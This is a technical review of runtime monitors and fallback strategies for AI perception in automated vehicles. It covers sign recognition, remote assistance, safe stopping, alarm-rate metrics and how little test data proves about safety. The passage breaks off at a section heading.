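A vehicle with two perception channels can keep driving on one when the other becomes doubtful. According to Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, many current systems respond to a fault by going straight to a safe state, for example by emergency braking. At high speed on a highway, a vehicle may not be able to reach a safe state immediately. Without a human driver to take over, it may have to keep driving on the remaining channel until it can reach one.

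Like the Connected Dependability Cage, their monitor compares the objects that different detectors report in a zone around the vehicle. It uses one detector for camera images and one for lidar. If an object in the zone stays unmatched until a time limit expires, the monitor reports a disagreement. Another component should then reduce the driving functions step by step.

The team tested the monitor on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in three scenes with a wooden dummy or a traffic light, and it gave the expected result each time. The tests cover only the alarm, because the team left the vehicle's reaction to later work. The two channels could also have been more independent. Both used the same type of detector, and the distances apparently came from the same lidar device, so an error in its range measurements could affect both object lists equally and go unnoticed.

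For speed-limit signs, the second channel has to be a map or another camera network, because lidar cannot read the number. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, combined three networks trained on GTSRB. They gave each possible confusion a severity level. Reading 60 as 120 has the highest level because it could lead to a serious accident, while mistaking a pedestrian-crossing sign for a school-crossing sign has the lowest. The most severe errors count 10 points, minor ones 1 and harmless ones 0. A network's risk score is its average number of points over all test images, and networks with lower scores get more weight in the vote.

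On about 6,300 test images, the best single network made 17 errors of the highest severity. When the team added up the three networks' confidence in each class, weighted by safety, the number fell to 11. This difference is small, but the severity levels are still useful because they show which confusions are most important for a safety action to prevent.

The voting rule determines whether the other networks can change the result. The safest network had 57% of the total weight, so if each network casts a weighted vote for one class, the other two can never outvote it and the vehicle gains nothing from them. With an ordinary majority vote, three different answers produce no result. A vehicle could reasonably fall back on the map or slow down at that point, but in the experiment Gao and colleagues used the least accurate network's answer. The three networks also receive the same image, so the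 same fog can mislead all of them.

### A simpler controller

Sharifi and colleagues mention another fallback, a less efficient component that engineers trust more than the learned one. For example, a controller could brake whenever the measured distance to an obstacle approaches the stopping distance. Engineers can check this rule for every speed if they have limits on the sensor error and the road's grip.

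The simple controller has to take over while it can still succeed. With the figures above, it needs at least 44 metres at 60 km/h, so a switch at 30 metres would come too late even if the controller worked perfectly. The controller also does not correct a wrong speed limit. If the classifier reads 60 as 120 and passes this on, even a verified controller will let the car travel at up to 120 km/h.

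### What remote assistants can do

For cars without a steering wheel, such as those of the robotaxi company Zoox, Aslansefat and colleagues suggest that someone in a control centre should drive the car. Zoox itself ruled out remote driving when it and six other companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey. In its answer, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, said that its remote staff can advise a truck but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it.

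In its reply, Waymo says the average time between a vehicle's request and the advice is "a matter of seconds". The vehicle keeps driving itself in the meantime and usually resolves the question before the advice arrives. Waymo adds that such requests are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time.

Most of this delay comes from the person, not the network. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way transmission time as about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the US and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 8 metres in 250 milliseconds, but 167 metres in the five seconds an assistant might take to look at the scene and reply.

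Transmission delay matters more when a person drives remotely. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Motional's data takes that long to travel from the vehicle to the assistant, and May Mobility's worst case is 500 milliseconds, though neither company lets its assistants drive.

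Tesla does allow it as a last resort. In its reply to the senator, the company wrote that staff can take control only at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less and can then drive at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). Specially trained Waymo staff can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph from a traffic lane onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training. Both tools are for cars that have already stopped or nearly stopped, so they cannot help a car that is approaching a doubtful sign at speed.

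Remote assistance adds to a vehicle's on-board fallbacks but cannot replace them, because the vehicle also needs a fallback for when no remote operator answers. In that case, an Aurora truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection, and Zoox's can pull over without help.

Assistance could also run short when the vehicles most need it. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. This may be enough when requests arrive independently, but fog can cause alarms in many cars at once. If 500 cars requested help at the same time and each request occupied an assistant for 20 seconds, the last cars would wait 140 seconds before anyone looked at their requests. All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their vehicles receive help,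 so outsiders cannot check whether the staffing would be enough.

The advice can also be wrong. The companies told the senator that their vehicles would reject unsafe suggestions, but the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Such errors are hard to prevent when the vehicle asks for help because its perception may be unreliable, since it has to use the same perception to judge the answer. It can reject a path that leads into an obstacle its lidar detects, but it may have no independent way to check whether a blurred sign shows 60 or 80.

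### When stopping is dangerous

A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state, but the risk depends on where the car stops. Suppose a car stops in the traffic lane of a fast road, in fog that limits visibility to 60 metres. A driver approaching at 100 km/h, who reacts after one second and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, needs 105 metres to stop and hits the stationary car at about 76 km/h. A driver approaching at 60 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking, would stop about 16 metres short of the car.

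Stopping can also be dangerous. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes a car that got stuck on a rail crossing on 17 November 2026. With the gates down and the warning lights flashing, it reversed through a barrier arm to get off the tracks, damaging the barrier. There is no report of a train hitting the car. If its software had treated any stationary position as safe, the car would have stayed on the tracks.

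A stopped car can also block other people. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that a woman spent 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars at an intersection and finally called the police. An ambulance could have got stuck the same way.

The vehicle should keep track of possible stopping places during normal driving. A shoulder, a lay-by or a car park is usually better than a traffic lane, and a rail crossing or the middle of an intersection is never acceptable. If the next good place is 800 metres away, a car at 40 km/h needs 72 seconds to reach it, and it must still find the lane and detect obstacles during that time. A monitor that switches off all camera perception at the first alarm would prevent this, so each alarm should affect only the functions that depend on the doubtful component.

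An operator can also act for the whole fleet by keeping its vehicles out of conditions they handle badly. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state barred Waymo's cars from freeways starting 11 November 2026, citing repeated entries into active construction zones. In one incident, three cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101, but no one was hurt. Waymo also temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Such a restriction is too slow to help a car already in difficulty, but it prevents later cars from needing a fallback on the same kind of road.

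### A Bayesian network that chooses the action

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* connects SafeML to a set of actions. Its setting is a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven leader at short distances. Arshadizadeh and four colleagues feed several kinds of information into a Bayesian network:

- the speed limit that the sign classifier predicts
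- SafeML's verdict on whether the image resembles the training data
- the vehicle's speed compared with the predicted limit
- the distance to the vehicle ahead
- the quality of the distance measurement, including whether leader and follower agree

From these, the network calculates a probability for each of six states, and each state has an action:

| State | Situation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | All conditions are satisfied | Drive normally |
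| S1 | One component is uncertain | Continue with caution and keep monitoring |
| S2 | Slight problem with distance or sensors | Drive cautiously |
| S3 | Unsafe distance or speed | Slow down at once |
| S4 | Several critical problems together | Brake hard and activate the fallback mode |
| S5 | Sign recognition is unreliable | Switch to a fallback such as basic adaptive cruise control |

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and a set distance from the vehicle ahead. In the fallback mode, it replaces the platoon's closer coordination.

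The study's 16 published cases produce only four different sets of probabilities, depending on whether SafeML flags the image and whether the car exceeds the predicted limit:

| SafeML flag | Speed | S0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Within limit | 42% | 14% | 12% | 15% | 13% | 4% |
| No | Above limit | 10% | 9% | 20% | 32% | 25% | 4% |
| Yes | Within limit | 2% | 3% | 6% | 13% | 22% | 54% |
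| Yes | Above limit | 3% | 4% | 10% | 18% | 23% | 42% |

The main result is in the third row. Without SafeML, a car whose classifier misreads a speed-limit sign can end up in S0 and keep driving normally, as long as its speed is below the misread limit. When SafeML flags the image, S5 becomes the most probable state and the car switches to the fallback, even if its speed and distance look fine.

But a much simpler rule would choose the same action in all these cases. It would use the fallback if SafeML flags the image, otherwise slow down if the car is going too fast, and otherwise drive normally. The network could do better than this rule by weighing a doubtful sign against a short distance or a poor sensor. The comparison does not test this, because the team kept the distances and sensor settings constant.

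Some of the probabilities are also hard to justify. When SafeML has flagged the image, driving above the limit raises the probability of the "fully safe" state from 2.4% to 3.0%. In the most favourable case, with no flag and an acceptable speed, S3, S4 and S5 still have a combined probability of 32%. Driving normally would be reckless if these figures were accurate, and if they are not, developers should calibrate them before using them to choose an action.

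Acting only on the most probable state can also leave out a necessary action. In the last row, the sign is doubtful and the car is going too fast. The most probable state is S5, so the car switches to adaptive cruise control, but slowing down is the action for S3 and S4. If the cruise control keeps the previous set speed, the car will still go too fast. It would be better to combine actions, or to choose the one with the lowest expected loss over all six states.

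The cases provide little evidence about the monitor's errors. SafeML wrongly flagged two correctly read images, and the study calls the resulting fallback "non-disruptive", but it did not measure the effect on traffic. In a real platoon, frequent switching could make vehicles brake and repeatedly open and close gaps. The discussion uses two unflagged cases to illustrate the effects of unnoticed errors, but according to the study's table, the classifier read both signs correctly. The team also did not evaluate whether the calculation would be fast enough for a moving vehicle. The formula for the flag contradicts the text beneath it, and anyone reproducing the work should follow the formula.

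### Conditional safety certificates

In 2013, Schneider and Trapp proposed a different way to choose an action, using conditional safety certificates. Each certificate contains a guarantee that holds only under certain conditions, which the system checks during operation. For example, a certificate could allow a ten-metre gap in a platoon if the distance sensor works, the lead vehicle's braking signals arrive in time and the sign monitor has not raised an alarm. If any condition fails, the vehicle has to use another certificate with a larger gap.

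Each condition is either true or false, so three conditions have eight combinations. Engineers can review the permitted action for each combination before release. A Bayesian network node with the same three inputs and six output states needs 40 probabilities, each of which someone has to justify.

A certificate has the disadvantage of treating a condition that barely holds the same as one that certainly holds. Suppose each of the three conditions is 95% likely to hold given the sensor readings. The certificate counts all three as true, but if they are independent, the probability that all three hold is only 86%. Arshadizadeh and colleagues raise this objection to yes-or-no conditions and offer the Bayesian network as the remedy.

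However, their network also receives SafeML's result as a yes-or-no flag. The limit is a p-value of 0.01, so data with a value of 0.011 counts as familiar and data with a value of 0.009 as unfamiliar, although the difference is negligible. A calibrated estimate of the error rate, such as the one Farhad and colleagues aim for with the SCUE, would preserve more information. Developers could also use such an estimate within a certificate, for instance by requiring the probability of a misread sign to be below 1%. The actions would remain few and easy to review, and the limit would account for the uncertainty.

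### A doubtful 60 km/h sign in fog

Suppose an automated car is driving on a country road at 80 km/h when fog reduces visibility to 60 metres. Its monitor has already raised an alarm based on the last few seconds of images. A speed-limit sign comes into view, and the classifier reads it as 60.

The car will pass the sign in 2.7 seconds. That is too little time for a new four-second batch, a handover or advice from a remote assistant, but just enough to slow down. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 54 metres to go from 80 to 60 km/h. If it waits one second before braking, it will still be doing about 67 km/h at the sign.

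| Choice | If the sign says 60 | If the sign says 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 60 | Correct | A slower trip, and perhaps impatient drivers behind |
| Stay at 80 | Above the limit, and too fast for the fog | Within the limit, but still too fast for the fog |
| Hand over to the driver | The driver takes control after the sign, possibly still at 80 | A hurried handover for no benefit |
| Ask a remote assistant | The answer comes after the sign | A few seconds of the assistant's time |
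| Stop in the lane | A high risk of a collision from behind | The same risk, again for no benefit |

Gao and colleagues score a severe error as 10 and a minor one as 1. Suppose that in such fog, 70% of the signs the classifier reads as 60 really are 60 signs and the rest are 80 signs. With these scores, slowing down has an expected error score of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, while staying at 80 has an expected error score of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Slowing down would be the better choice whenever the chance of a 60 limit was above 1 in 11, or about 9%, even if the reading were probably wrong. This is the rule of Taylor and colleagues again, with one dangerous error counting as much as ten unnecessary reactions.

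The car can then check the speed limit on the map. If the map also gives 60, the car can accept that limit. If it gives 80, the car should still keep to 60 for now, because the sign may show a temporary limit. The fog alone requires a speed below 72 km/h. While slowing down, the car can also widen its gap to the vehicle ahead.

If the car were driving at 60 and the classifier read a doubtful sign as 80, the dangerous error would instead be to accept a wrong reading, so the car should stay at 60 until the map or another sign confirms the higher limit. A doubtful reading can therefore justify lowering the speed but not raising it.

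This rule has an exception on fast roads. If a car at 120 km/h misreads a sign as 60 and brakes hard, a vehicle behind may hit it. Gao and colleagues rate this error as equal in severity to misreading 60 as 120. When a doubtful reading would require a large drop in speed, the car should check the map first and slow down gradually, unless it needs to brake for another reason.

If the fog thickens until the car cannot see far enough to drive at a reasonable speed, it should head for the next lay-by while it can still find the lane. The car also needs a rule for returning to normal driving if the fog clears. With a single threshold, small changes in the distance between the batches and the training data could make the car speed up and slow down repeatedly. Developers can prevent this with two thresholds. For example, the car could enter the cautious mode when the distance rises above 0.15 and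 leave it only after the distance has stayed below 0.10 for three batches in a row.

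## Testing whether the monitoring makes the vehicle safer

A monitor makes a vehicle safer only if its alarms leave time for a safety action, and if needless actions do less harm than useful actions prevent. Most published tests measure only how well the monitor separates bad inputs from good ones.

### Alarm rates when bad inputs are rare

The detection rate, or true-alarm rate, is the share of bad inputs that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of good inputs that raise one. A "bad" input can be one that the component gets wrong or one from outside the training distribution. Ferreira and colleagues point out that testers can use the same images under either definition and only have to change the labels. The two rates therefore mean little unless the tester states which definition the labels follow.

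Neither rate depends on how common bad inputs are, but the value of an alarm does. If *π* is the share of bad inputs, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are correct = *π* × *d* / (*π* × *d* + (1 − *π*) × *f*)

Suppose a car checks one four-second batch after another, and 0.1% of the batches are out of scope. The monitor detects 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. Of the 900 batches in an hour, an average of 0.9 are out of scope. The monitor raises about 0.8 correct alarms and 45 false ones an hour, so only 1.8% of its alarms are correct. Detecting every out-of-scope batch would increase this share to only 2.0%. With detection still at 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%, or about one in 1,100 in-scope batches, for half of the alarms to be correct.

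A test set in which half of the inputs are bad hides this problem, because 95% of the alarms would be correct at the same two rates. Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the monitor judges correctly, is also misleading. In the example, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

### AUROC and the 95% measures

Researchers often compare monitors without choosing a threshold, usually by their AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a random bad input gets a more suspicious score than a random good one. Azeem and colleagues used it to compare their 19 monitors.

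A monitor can have a high AUROC but no usable threshold. Suppose the scores of good batches are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of bad batches have a mean of 2.33 and the same distribution otherwise. The AUROC is then 95%. To detect 95% of the bad batches, the monitor needs a threshold of 0.68, which 25% of the good batches exceed. At 900 batches an hour, this causes more than 220 false alarms an hour. If the developers allow only one false alarm an hour, the threshold rises to 3.06 and the monitor detects 23% of the bad batches.

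The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is more informative than the AUROC because it describes the monitor at one threshold. It is easy to confuse with a measure that Ferreira and colleagues list, the detection rate when the monitor accepts 95% of the good inputs. In the example, the false-alarm rate is 25% and the detection rate is 75%. The threshold behind each measure may be far from any that a vehicle could use.

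Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, report both kinds of figure for the same monitor. It predicts whether a driving network's planned path will bring the car within a metre of another road user, so it covers planning as well as perception. On recorded drives from the public nuScenes dataset, its AUROC was between 90% and 91% for four different planners. At one false alarm every two minutes, it detected only 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes. The planned path was dangerous at 7% to 8% of the moments scored, far more than the 0.1% in the batch example.

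### What counts as one false alarm

A false-alarm rate depends on what the tester divides by. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) predicts when drivers will take control from an automated system. With one threshold, the false-alarm rate was 5.3% when calculated over short intervals and 10.0% over the longer windows that contain them. According to the study, neither is a rate per driving hour.

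Counting frames also exaggerates the number of separate alarms, since one harmless object can trigger dozens in a row. Xiong and colleagues therefore treat a run of consecutive alarms as one event. They count the event as a false alarm if no dangerous moment occurs during it or in the next three seconds.

*BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting transitions between human and automated driving, reports results per driving hour. At one false alarm an hour, the best models predicted 2%, 7% and 28% of the transitions in three tasks. These models predict what drivers and vehicles will do rather than perception errors, but perception monitors also need to be tested for the share of errors they detect at a given hourly rate of false alarms.

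An alarm can also be correct but come too late. In the takeover study, a stricter threshold caught 33% of the takeovers, but only 20% at least one second in advance. Even a one-second warning would be too short for most of the safety actions available to a car.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, start from the consequences. For each input, they assign a safety score *S* to what happens afterwards and a mission score *M* to the progress the vehicle makes. They then compare the vehicle without the monitor, the vehicle with the monitor, and a vehicle whose component never makes a mistake:

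safety gain = average of (*S* with monitor − *S* without monitor)

residual hazard = average of (*S* with perfect component − *S* with monitor)

availability cost = average of (*M* without monitor − *M* with monitor)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored component, so their sum must be the same for every monitor tested on the same data.

In the simplest version, *S* is 0 when the monitor accepts a wrong output and 1 otherwise, and *M* is 0 when it rejects a correct output and 1 otherwise. Suppose a classifier misreads 100 of 1,000 signs, and the monitor rejects 70 of the misread signs and 90 of the 900 read correctly. The safety gain is 0.07, the residual hazard is 0.03 and the availability cost is 0.09. The detection rate is the safety gain divided by the fraction of outputs that are wrong (0.07/0.1 = 70%), and the false-alarm rate is the availability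 cost divided by the fraction that are correct (0.09/0.9 = 10%).

The framework becomes more useful when errors differ in severity. Suppose ten of the 100 misreadings are severe and count 1 each, while the other 90 are minor and count 0.1 each:

| Monitor | Minor errors caught | Severe errors caught | Detection rate | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 70% | 0.007 | 0.012 |
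| B | 40 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 48% | 0.012 | 0.007 |

Monitor B detects fewer errors but removes more of the hazard.

Guerin and colleagues show how much the scoring matters with a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars in CARLA. The monitor stops the car if the camera image has too little contrast or if a detected object appears implausibly suddenly. They ran the scene 53 times with twelve kinds of image disturbance and scored the same monitor in two ways:

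| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| By accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The first row corresponds to a detection rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of about 9%, which seems good. In the second row, the monitor prevented half of the accidents but reduced the car's driving time by 80%. The reduction is so large because one alarm stops the car for the rest of the run. If false alarms occurred independently in 9% of the frames, the first one would come after about 12 frames on average, and each run has 220 frames.

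The monitor prevented four of about eight accidents (15% of 53 runs), too few to measure precisely what share it prevents. If the runs were independent, the true share could be anywhere between 16% and 84%. The simulated car also stops instantly, between one frame and the next, which no real car can do.

Rejecting an output is not always safe either. In another test, the team monitored a drone choosing an emergency landing site. The safety gain was 0.805 when scored by candidate sites, but only 0.108 when scored by the site where the drone would finally land. For some images the gain was negative, because the monitor had rejected a good site and left only worse options. Hard braking after a false alarm can also make a car less safe.

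### How the fuzzy monitor scored

Salvi and colleagues used the simplest version of this framework to test their fuzzy monitor, which expresses its judgements as readable rules. They compared it with three other classifiers trained on the same data and with a monitor that raised alarms at random. They used only the 87% of their validation images that met the operational design domain they had derived. They scored each monitor twice, once counting every image with a missed object and once counting only hazardous misses, in which the detector overlooked a stopped car ahead.

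| Monitor | Safety gain, all misses | Residual hazard, all misses | Availability cost, all misses | Safety gain, hazardous misses | Availability cost, hazardous misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2018 | 0.1942 | 0.2357 | 0.0015 | 0.4311 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.1846 | 0.2902 | 0.2082 | 0.0022 | 0.3906 |
| Decision tree | 0.1935 | 0.2209 | 0.2064 | 0.0011 | 0.3956 |
| Neural network | 0.0327 | 0.4422 | 0.0497 | 0.0048 | 0.7686 |
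| Fuzzy | 0.0175 | 0.3968 | 0.0145 | 0 | 0.0320 |

The fuzzy monitor has the lowest availability cost in both tests, but also the lowest safety gain, and it caught none of the hazardous misses. These scores do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the monitor increases safety more than other monitors do.

In the table, safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the same total in every row, but for all misses the totals range from 0.396 to 0.475. All the figures except the random monitor's residual hazard fit if the test set had 2,292 images, 1,088 of them with a missed object, and if the team divided some rows by 2,292 and others by all 2,626 validation images.

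On this reading, the fuzzy monitor raised 84 alarms, of which 46 were correct. It caught 4% of the errors and had a false-alarm rate of 3%. The decision tree caught 47% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 45%, and the random monitor caught 49% with a false-alarm rate of 51%. None of them separated good images from bad ones much better than chance. The fuzzy monitor reduced availability only slightly, mainly because it rarely raised an alarm.

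Salvi and colleagues argue that the gain was low because of the choice of conditions: the detector already works reliably in this operational design domain, so a monitor can add little. But if the detector missed an object in 47% of the images, the monitor had many misses to detect. The argument is stronger for hazardous misses, since there seem to have been only 13. The neural network caught 11 of these, but it also rejected 77% of the images without a hazardous miss.

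In the team's safety argument, the tracking software loses a car only after nine consecutive misses, and a crash follows after five more misses. Testing whether the monitor would react within those 14 frames requires a sequence of images, rather than single images, and a vehicle that can brake.

### What stored datasets leave out

Testers can use three settings, each of which leaves different questions open:

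| Setting | What testers can measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stored dataset | Detection and false-alarm rates of many monitors on the same labelled inputs | Whether acting on the alarms would prevent accidents |
| Closed-loop simulation | Accidents and delays with and without the monitor, from the same starting point | How often such situations occur, and whether real sensors fail in the same way |
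| Road operation | Real conditions, and false alarms per hour | What would have happened without an intervention, and the miss rate for rare hazards |

Stored datasets are cheap to use, but they rarely contain labelled examples of the conditions a monitor should detect. According to Ferreira and colleagues, researchers usually create these examples. They represent unfamiliar objects by leaving a class out of the training data or adding images from another collection, and they represent weather and sensor faults by altering ordinary images.

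Excluding a class from training makes the test too easy for monitors that measure unfamiliarity. The classifier gets every image of that class wrong because the correct answer is not among its options. Unfamiliarity therefore always coincides with error for these images, which it does not on the road.

Artificial fog has the opposite fault of changing too little. A filter alters the pixels, but in real fog drivers also switch on their lights and slow down, the road may be wet, and drops may collect on the lens. If developers use the same filter for tuning and testing, they may measure only how well the monitor recognises the filter. Farhad and colleagues' thresholds, tuned on a missing class, failed on artificial fog and frost, and the difference between artificial and real fog may be just as large. Developers could check this with a modest set of real recordings. If the same statistical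 distance corresponds to a 10% error rate in artificial fog and 40% in real fog, the artificial images are a poor substitute.

Testing on altered images can also make a weak monitor look useful. Guerin and colleagues changed the brightness of small photographs and tested a monitor that used the classifier's own features. Calculated from their scores, it caught 23% of the classifier's errors and rejected 23% of its correct answers, as a random monitor with the same number of alarms would. A second monitor, which used features from a separate network, caught 57% of the errors but rejected 45% of the correct answers. The second monitor's advantage in safety gain was much larger when the team graded both monitors by whether they recognised the altered images.

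### Closing the loop in simulation

In a closed-loop simulation, the vehicle's reaction changes the next image. If the car brakes after an alarm, the next images show the obstacle from farther away than they would have without braking. A car that drifts out of its lane gets images that its training data may not include. Ferreira and colleagues describe a comparison by Haq and colleagues in which simulation exposed several safety violations that tests on stored data had not.

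Testers still have to find situations in which the monitor matters, because many perception errors are harmless. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes software that searches for the border between harmless and dangerous errors. The software develops a set of driving scenarios and a set of component behaviours in parallel, then simulates combinations of the two. It found distinct parts of the border more effectively than a random search or a standard genetic algorithm.

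The border is blurred because simulated pedestrians in CARLA move at random. The same scenario with the same perception error can end safely in one run and in a collision in the next, so testers need to repeat each run. Such border cases are useful for comparing monitors, but they cannot be used to estimate an accident rate per hour because ordinary driving contains far fewer of them.

Few evaluations published in 2025 and 2026 test a perception monitor in a closed loop, where its output affects how the vehicle drives. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) comes close to the comparison that Guerin and colleagues recommend. It compares 54 CARLA scenarios run with perfect perception, with learned perception, and with learned perception plus a module that corrects it during the drive. With learned perception alone, 45 scenarios ended in a collision or with the car leaving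 its lane. All 54 ended safely with perfect perception, so the controllers were not at fault. The correction module prevented 33 of the 45 failures and caused none in the other nine scenarios.

The safety gain, scored by scenario, is 33/54, or 0.61, and the residual hazard is 12/54, or 0.22. The 12 remaining failures occurred where the perception errors were larger than the module's data-based model allowed for. Such errors are more likely in new conditions, so these failures could be more common there. The availability cost would need a separate measure, such as how much longer each trip took.

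Xiong and colleagues connected their collision monitor to a simple reaction, braking to a standstill and staying there. In a simulator that generates realistic camera images, the share of runs with a collision fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. The improvement depended strongly on the situation:

| Scenario | Collisions without monitor | Collisions with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 0.6% |
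| Road user approaching from the side | 70.0% | 14.8% |
| Road user approaching head-on | 85.2% | 55.6% |

Braking is of limited use against a car approaching head-on. A simple rule that checked whether the planned path overlapped with the predicted positions of other road users reduced the overall collision rate to 33.3%, so the trained monitor accounts for only part of the benefit. All the scenarios were designed to be dangerous, and needless stops carried no penalty. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the braking policy at the low collision rate of normal driving.

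The designs of two other studies address some of these gaps, although both monitor the safety of the whole driving system. *EvoEye* (2026) runs the complete Apollo driving software in simulation, so that real perception errors reach the planner, and tests highway cut-ins and intersections without protected turns. *AutoAgent0* (2026) evaluates its monitor on 80 pairs of CARLA routes, each with one familiar and one altered version. Such pairs let testers measure false alarms and detections on nearly the same drive.

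Simulation also makes it possible to ask whether a particular alarm was worth acting on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, saved the state of simulated robot arms during a task, then replayed it with and without an intervention. They also worked out how many false alarms a monitor can afford. In simplified form:

highest acceptable *f* = *π*/(1 − *π*) × *d* × (saving per correct alarm / cost per false alarm)

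For robot arms that stop and start again after an alarm, even a perfect and immediate detector would help only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%. The real monitors passed the usual detection and timing measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of them was better than never intervening when judged by the cost of completing the task.

The same formula applies to the car with 45 false alarms an hour. With *π* at 0.1% and *d* at 90%, a false-alarm rate of 5% is acceptable only if a correct alarm prevents at least 56 times as much harm as a false alarm causes. That is plausible if the car responds to an alarm by slowing by 5 km/h, but not if it brakes to a halt in traffic.

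### Turning road decisions into labels

Nobody can replay the same moment on the road. Aslam and colleagues implemented both of their monitors in a test vehicle, which few other teams have done. Such trials can show that a monitor works with real sensors and runs fast enough for traffic. Measuring how often it is wrong takes far more driving, and someone has to label its decisions afterwards.

Storing all the data for this is expensive. The sensors in Aslam and colleagues' project produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre. To store less, operators could record only after alarms and during randomly chosen periods without alarms, then use the misses they find in those periods to estimate the total number of misses.

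*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how to label each decision by a monitor that either allows the vehicle's planned action or intervenes. If the monitor allows the action, the labeller can see what happened next. If it intervenes, the intervention may have removed the danger, so a safe outcome does not show whether the alarm was needed. The labeller then has to reconstruct from the recorded data what would have happened without the intervention, including how other road users might have reacted.

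They illustrate this with an invented log. In one entry, the car is 22.4 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 metres per second when the monitor intervenes. According to the reconstruction, the car could have continued safely, so the intervention is a false alarm. Two entries later, at 20.9 metres and the same closing speed, the monitor allows the action and a violation follows, so this entry is a miss.

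One way to avoid most reconstructions is to run the monitor in shadow mode, where it records its decisions but the vehicle does not act on them, so the labeller can observe what happens after every alarm unless a safety driver steps in. But shadow mode does not test whether the safety action works.

In another example, the complete log contains 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions, with two false alarms and two misses. The overall error rate is 0.008%, but if only 100 of the decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed 2% of those.

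Wrong labels can easily outnumber so few real errors. If labellers wrongly marked one decision in 1,000 as an error, they would add about 50 errors to the four real ones, and the estimated error rate would be 0.11%. If they checked only the interventions, they would find neither of the misses. Salako and Muhammad study logs that record when the monitor failed but not whether the failure was a false alarm or a miss; they do not model wrong labels.

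### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a monitor misses a dangerous situation with probability *p*. The probability that it misses none in *n* independent situations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence follows from:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 situations without a miss, the true miss rate could still be 1%. With one miss, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and with two to about 6.3/*n*. For small *n*, the exact formula gives a somewhat lower limit. The fuzzy monitor caught none of 13 hazardous misses, so its true detection rate for them could be as high as 21%.

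Here *n* is the number of independent dangerous situations, so a thousand frames of one overturned truck count as one. If a hazard occurs once every 10,000 kilometres, a fleet has to drive 3 million kilometres without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.01%, the fleet has to drive 300 million kilometres without a miss.

The same rule applies to false alarms over time. The nuScenes recordings that Xiong and colleagues used for testing last 50 minutes. Even if their monitor had raised no false alarm in that time, the true rate could have been as high as 3.6 an hour. They say the recordings are too short to measure a rate of one false alarm an hour. Showing that the rate is no higher than that would require at least three hours without a false alarm.

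Simulation can produce dangerous situations faster, but accidents may still be too few for a comparison. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested several ways of choosing where in the camera image to run a detector. It counted only collisions that the car could have prevented by braking, and found between two and eight in 465 runs, depending on the method. If the runs were independent and two methods were equally safe, ten collisions would split eight to two or more unevenly by chance about 11% of the time. The study could distinguish the methods better by counting needless hard braking and missed braking, which occur more often.

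Testers can also simulate rare hazards far more often than they occur and then weight the results to reflect the hazards' real frequency, a technique called importance sampling. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how accurate the assumed frequencies and the simulator are.

### After the first failure

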